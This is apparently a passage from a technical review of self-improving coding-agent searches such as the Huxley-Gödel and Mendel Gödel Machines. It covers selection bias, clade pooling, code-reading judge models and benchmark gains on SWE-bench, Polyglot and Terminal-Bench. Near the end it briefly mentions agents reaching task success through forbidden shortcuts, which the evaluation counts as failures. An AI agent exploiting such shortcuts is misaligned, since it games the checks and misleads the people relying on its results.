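Suppose all variants have a true success rate of 40%, each parent has three children, and only the variants at the bottom of the tree have scores, each from 10 runs. Each parent of those variants takes the highest of its three children's scores, which averages about 53%. Each grandparent takes the highest of nine scores, which averages about 63%, and each great-grandparent takes the highest of 27, which averages about 71%.

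A large branch therefore looks better than a small one even if their variants are equally good. If the search then adds more variants to the large branch, the branch's highest score is likely to rise again.

Choosing a descendant with one set of data and estimating its value with another removes most of this bias. The search can split each variant's runs in half, pick the best descendant using one half, and score it using the other. Double Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, works similarly.

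To compare the options, suppose a variant has nine descendants with 20 runs each, and their true success rates vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of them is truly at 47.4% on average. If every run uses a different task, the three ways to value the branch give roughly:

| Method | Average value | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 57.9% | 7 |
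| Choose on 10 runs, value on the other 10 | 42.3% | 16 |
| Average over all 180 runs | 40.0% | 4 |

The highest score is about 10 points too high. Choosing a descendant with half of the runs and scoring it with the other half gives an unbiased estimate of its value, but the chosen descendant is often not the best one, and an estimate from ten runs is noisy. Swapping the halves, repeating the calculation and averaging the two results would reduce the noise.

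The average is 7 points below the best descendant's true rate, but this matters less when the search only has to rank branches. With three descendants instead of nine, the highest score would fall by about 8 points and the split estimate by 1, while the average would stay the same. The average is therefore a reasonable choice when variants have few runs. With hundreds of runs per variant, the best descendant's score would be more useful because it would have little noise.

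### Predicting which lineages will do well

Wang and colleagues tested whether pooled scores predict good descendants better than a variant's own score does. They compared their method with the Darwin Gödel Machine and with SICA, an earlier system that always edits the highest-scoring variant. After each search, they took the highest score among a variant's descendants as its actual potential. For their own method, they left the branch containing that highest score out of the prediction, along with the variant's own results. The correlations were:

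| Search | SWE-bench, weighted by runs | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted by runs | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.87 |

The pooled score did better in every column, though only slightly on SWE-bench without weighting. But the measure of potential is a maximum of noisy scores. If every descendant has a true success rate of 40% and is run 10 times, a variant with 20 descendants gets a measured potential of about 69%, and one with two descendants gets about 49%. A predictor could therefore do well partly by identifying variants with many descendants.

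The comparison has other weaknesses. Each correlation comes from a different search tree, and some trees may be more predictable than others. Variants in one tree also share descendants, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated variants. Retesting the best descendants on new tasks would give a cleaner measure of potential.

### Results on the search tasks

The main comparison gave each method 800 task runs and the same starting agent. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 made the edits and GPT-5 mini ran the 60 tasks, which came from the first two testing stages of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Polyglot percentages fit a set of 59 tasks, although Wang and colleagues do not give that number.

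| Agent | SWE-bench Verified | Tasks solved, of 60 | Polyglot | Tasks solved, of 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | 24 | 20.3% | 12 |
| SICA | 50.0% | 30 | 25.4% | 15 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 32 | 27.1% | 16 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 34 | 30.5% | 18 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by two tasks on each benchmark. If two agents get different results on a fifth of 60 tasks, the difference in their scores has a standard error of about 3.5 tasks, so the two agents could be equally good. The results are even weaker evidence about which method is better on average, because only one search is reported for each. SICA was also at a disadvantage on SWE-bench, where it ran into repeated errors after 360 runs.

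The ten-task gain over the starting agent on SWE-bench is about three standard errors. But the same tasks guided the search, so the winner's curse has probably inflated the gain.

The saving in computing time is clearer. On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine used 1,231. On Polyglot, they used 347 and 2,385, and SICA used 572. Every method had the same limit on task runs. Wang and colleagues attribute the saving to testing and editing in parallel, which is possible because the search can continue without waiting for a variant to finish a full round of tests.

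A longer search used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 runs. The success rate rose from 53.2% (266 tasks) to 61.4% (307 tasks). This gain is about four standard errors, but it was again measured on the tasks that guided the search.

### Results on other tasks

Wang and colleagues then ran the agent from the longer search on SWE-bench Lite, which has 300 tasks, 93 of them also in SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 49.0% of the full set, compared with 44.0% for the starting agent. On the 207 unseen tasks, it solved 83 (40.1%), compared with 72 (34.8%) for the starting agent.

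This is stronger evidence than the scores on the search tasks, because the unseen tasks did not affect which agent the search returned. It is still not conclusive. If the agents disagree on a fifth of the tasks, the 5.3-point gain has a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval of about −1 to 11 points. The gain is smaller than the 8.2 points on the search tasks, as expected from the winner's curse, but the difference could be noise.

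The same test compared the evolved agent with SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent. With both using GPT-5 mini, the evolved agent solved 83 of the unseen tasks and SWE-agent solved 82. This supports the claim that the search matched a good human design, but not that it surpassed one.

The method did less well in a comparison by Liu and colleagues, who gave it 200 runs with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The agent went from solving 30 of the Polyglot search tasks to solving 46. They then tested it on samples of two other benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, which has harder repository tasks. If each sample had 60 tasks, as the percentages suggest, the starting agent solved 35 of the 120 and the evolved agent solved 34. This does not show that the Polyglot gain was luck, because short exercises may be poor preparation for work on large repositories.

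### More evidence behind each edit

Liu and colleagues kept the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rules for adding, testing and choosing variants, but changed what the proposer reads before an edit. In the original method, the proposer reads the log of one failed task, which may have failed by chance. Their Mendel Gödel Machine can also give it two logs from the same variant on different tasks, or logs from two variants on the same task. A fault that appears in both logs of one variant is more likely to be a real weakness than one that appears in a single log. If one variant solved a task that another failed, comparing the logs can show what the failing variant should do differently.

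These comparisons reuse existing logs, so they need no extra task runs. But comparing two variants requires a task that both have attempted. To create more overlap, the search is more likely to choose tasks that some earlier variant failed.

Testing variants more often on tasks that others have failed can distort their scores. Suppose a variant passes 30% of the previously failed tasks and 90% of the rest, and the benchmark has equal numbers of each. Its true success rate is 60%, but if three-quarters of its runs use previously failed tasks, its score will average only 45%. The search starts with no recorded failures, so this penalty falls mainly on later variants. Weighting the results to match the benchmark's mix of tasks would correct the distortion.

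With 200 runs and 24 edits, the new method solved 47 of the 60 SWE-bench tasks, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine solved 44. On Polyglot, they solved 55 and 46 of the 59 tasks, respectively. The Polyglot lead is about 2.6 standard errors, too large for luck in the final test to explain easily. It could still come from one lucky search, since Liu and colleagues ran few repeats.

Without comparisons between variants, the new method solved 44 Polyglot tasks, two fewer than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither of the new method's two kinds of comparison. The remaining kind may be slightly harmful on its own, but more probably, differences of a few tasks between searches are common.

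The results on other benchmarks are more convincing. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent solved 49 of 120 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, 14 more than the starting agent. This gain is about three standard errors, and these tasks did not guide the search. Liu and colleagues also ran the SWE-bench agent with two DeepSeek models, and it again beat the starting agent by a wide margin. However, that test reused the 60 search tasks, so the result could still reflect fitting to those tasks, though not luck in the original runs.

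### Judging code before testing it

A language model can also compare variants by reading their code. Fu and colleagues give a judge model the complete code of a new variant and one existing variant, and the judge predicts which is better. It compares the new variant with up to ten strong existing ones this way and is not given the tasks or their results. Ten comparisons cost about $0.44, while testing a variant on 50 Polyglot tasks with o3-mini costs about $6.

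The search combines the judgments with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each variant i a strength θ_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = θ_i / (θ_i + θ_j).

It then picks parents based on their rank by strength, their rank by score, and how often it has already edited them. It scores all variants on the same fixed tasks, so no variant gains or loses from drawing easy or hard ones.

Errors in the judgments should be mostly unrelated to luck in the task runs, so the two kinds of evidence can correct each other. Fu and colleagues tested this on Terminal-Bench by picking agents in several ways and then running each three times on all 89 tasks:

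| Agent | Score on 50 search tasks | Average on all 89 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 (28%) | 29.2% |
| Highest score, search with judge | 19 of 50 (38%) | 28.1% |
| Judge's first choice | 18 of 50 (36%) | 36.7% |
| Highest score, search without judge | 19 of 50 (38%) | 29.2% |

Both top scorers appeared to gain 10 points, but both gains disappeared on retesting. The variant the judge chose had first scored one task lower, but it kept its gain. On retesting, it beat the top scorer from the same search by 8.6 points, which is more than three standard errors based on the run-to-run noise that Zeng and colleagues measured on this benchmark.

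The judge ranked the top scorer lower because of problems in its code. The main addition was a program for checking the agent's work, but it was off by default, so the judge expected it to do nothing in ordinary runs. The judge also noticed that the agent started a new shell for every command, although it was described as keeping the old one open. Someone reading the code can find an edit that never took effect, which is impossible from a score on 50 tasks alone.

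These results come from one search per condition. Overall, the ranking from a weaker judge, GPT-5, still correlated well with the variants' full benchmark scores (0.71, against 0.72 for the stronger judge). But among its top five variants, GPT-5 ordered only half of the pairs correctly, no better than chance. More comparisons would not help if a judge consistently preferred a style of code that does not improve results.

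Fu and colleagues repeated their Polyglot search with o3-mini. In four searches, the final agents solved between 32.0% and 35.6% of the full benchmark, while a single search without the judge reached 29.8%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7% with the same model. All four results were similar, so luck is a less likely explanation, although the full benchmark includes the 50 tasks used in the search.

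Predicting an edit's effect with a simple formula takes less compute. Thompson sampling uses no information about a variant before its first test, so it draws a success rate for every untested variant from a distribution with a mean of 50%, whatever the variant's code. Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, instead score eight proposed edits before running any of them, and test only the most promising. The score is a weighted sum of the parent's success rate and eight numbers that summarise the text of the edit. To find the weights, each search first tests 96 edits four times on each of 16 tasks.

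This study also provides one of the better tests of clade pooling. Darzi and colleagues used separate tasks to fit the formula, guide the search and evaluate the final agent. They ran every method 12 times in each setting, with the same total number of task runs. HumanEval+ contains the HumanEval programming problems with stricter tests. The average success rates on held-out tasks were:

| Benchmark and model | Starting agent | Best of the 96 edits | Parent's score only | Clade pooling | Edit scoring |
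|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 82.3% | 85.1% | 85.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| HumanEval+, GPT-4o | 81.2% | 82.8% | 84.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Polyglot, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.4% | 60.6% | 60.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| Polyglot, GPT-4o | 22.0% | 24.2% | 23.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

Clade pooling improved on the starting agent by 3.7 to 6.6 points. These gains are about three to five standard errors, counting variation between runs, so the searches found real improvements. But the experiment reproduced only part of the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each new variant ran on all 48 or 64 tasks that guided the search, and the search returned the top scorer instead of choosing by a low percentile.

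Edit scoring had the highest average in all four settings, but its lead over clade pooling is uncertain. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, the lead was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.9 to 4.7. The formula predicted success rates weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.18 to 0.34 between predicted and measured rates. Edit scoring also used about two-thirds or more of the budget to label the 96 edits, which left enough for only 24 new variants, compared with 144 or 176 for clade pooling. The weak predictions may still have helped because they let the search discard seven of every eight proposals without testing them.

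### Retesting before building on a variant

*DarwinX* retests each variant that passes its first screen before building on it. For the screen, Zhang and colleagues compare the child's success rate with its parent's on each task, then add up the changes. A child passes if the total is positive and its losses on individual tasks add up to no more than a set limit.

Luck makes this second requirement harder to meet, because the limit counts only losses and gains on other tasks do not cancel them. Suppose a child is exactly as good as its parent, and both attempt a task three times with a 50% chance of success each time. The child will sometimes do worse by luck, and its average measured loss, counting gains as zero, is about 0.16 of a task. Over ten such tasks, the expected loss is about 1.6 tasks, so a very strict limit would reject many harmless edits.

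Zhang and colleagues also merge variants that solve different tasks, and keep the merged variant only if it solves every task that any of its parents solved. This standard has a similar problem, because a parent may have solved some of those tasks by luck. Their system rejected every merge in its search on WebArena-Infinity, a benchmark of tasks in web applications. Lucky solves may be one reason, but some edits may also have worked badly together.

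The search on that benchmark used 300 artificial tasks graded by a language model. The final test used 1,260 other tasks graded by fixed programs. The agent used GPT-5.5 throughout, and its success rate on the final test rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting any success that relied on a forbidden shortcut as a failure. Neither the winner's curse nor a fault in the search's grader could produce a gain of almost 50 points on separate tasks with a separate grader.
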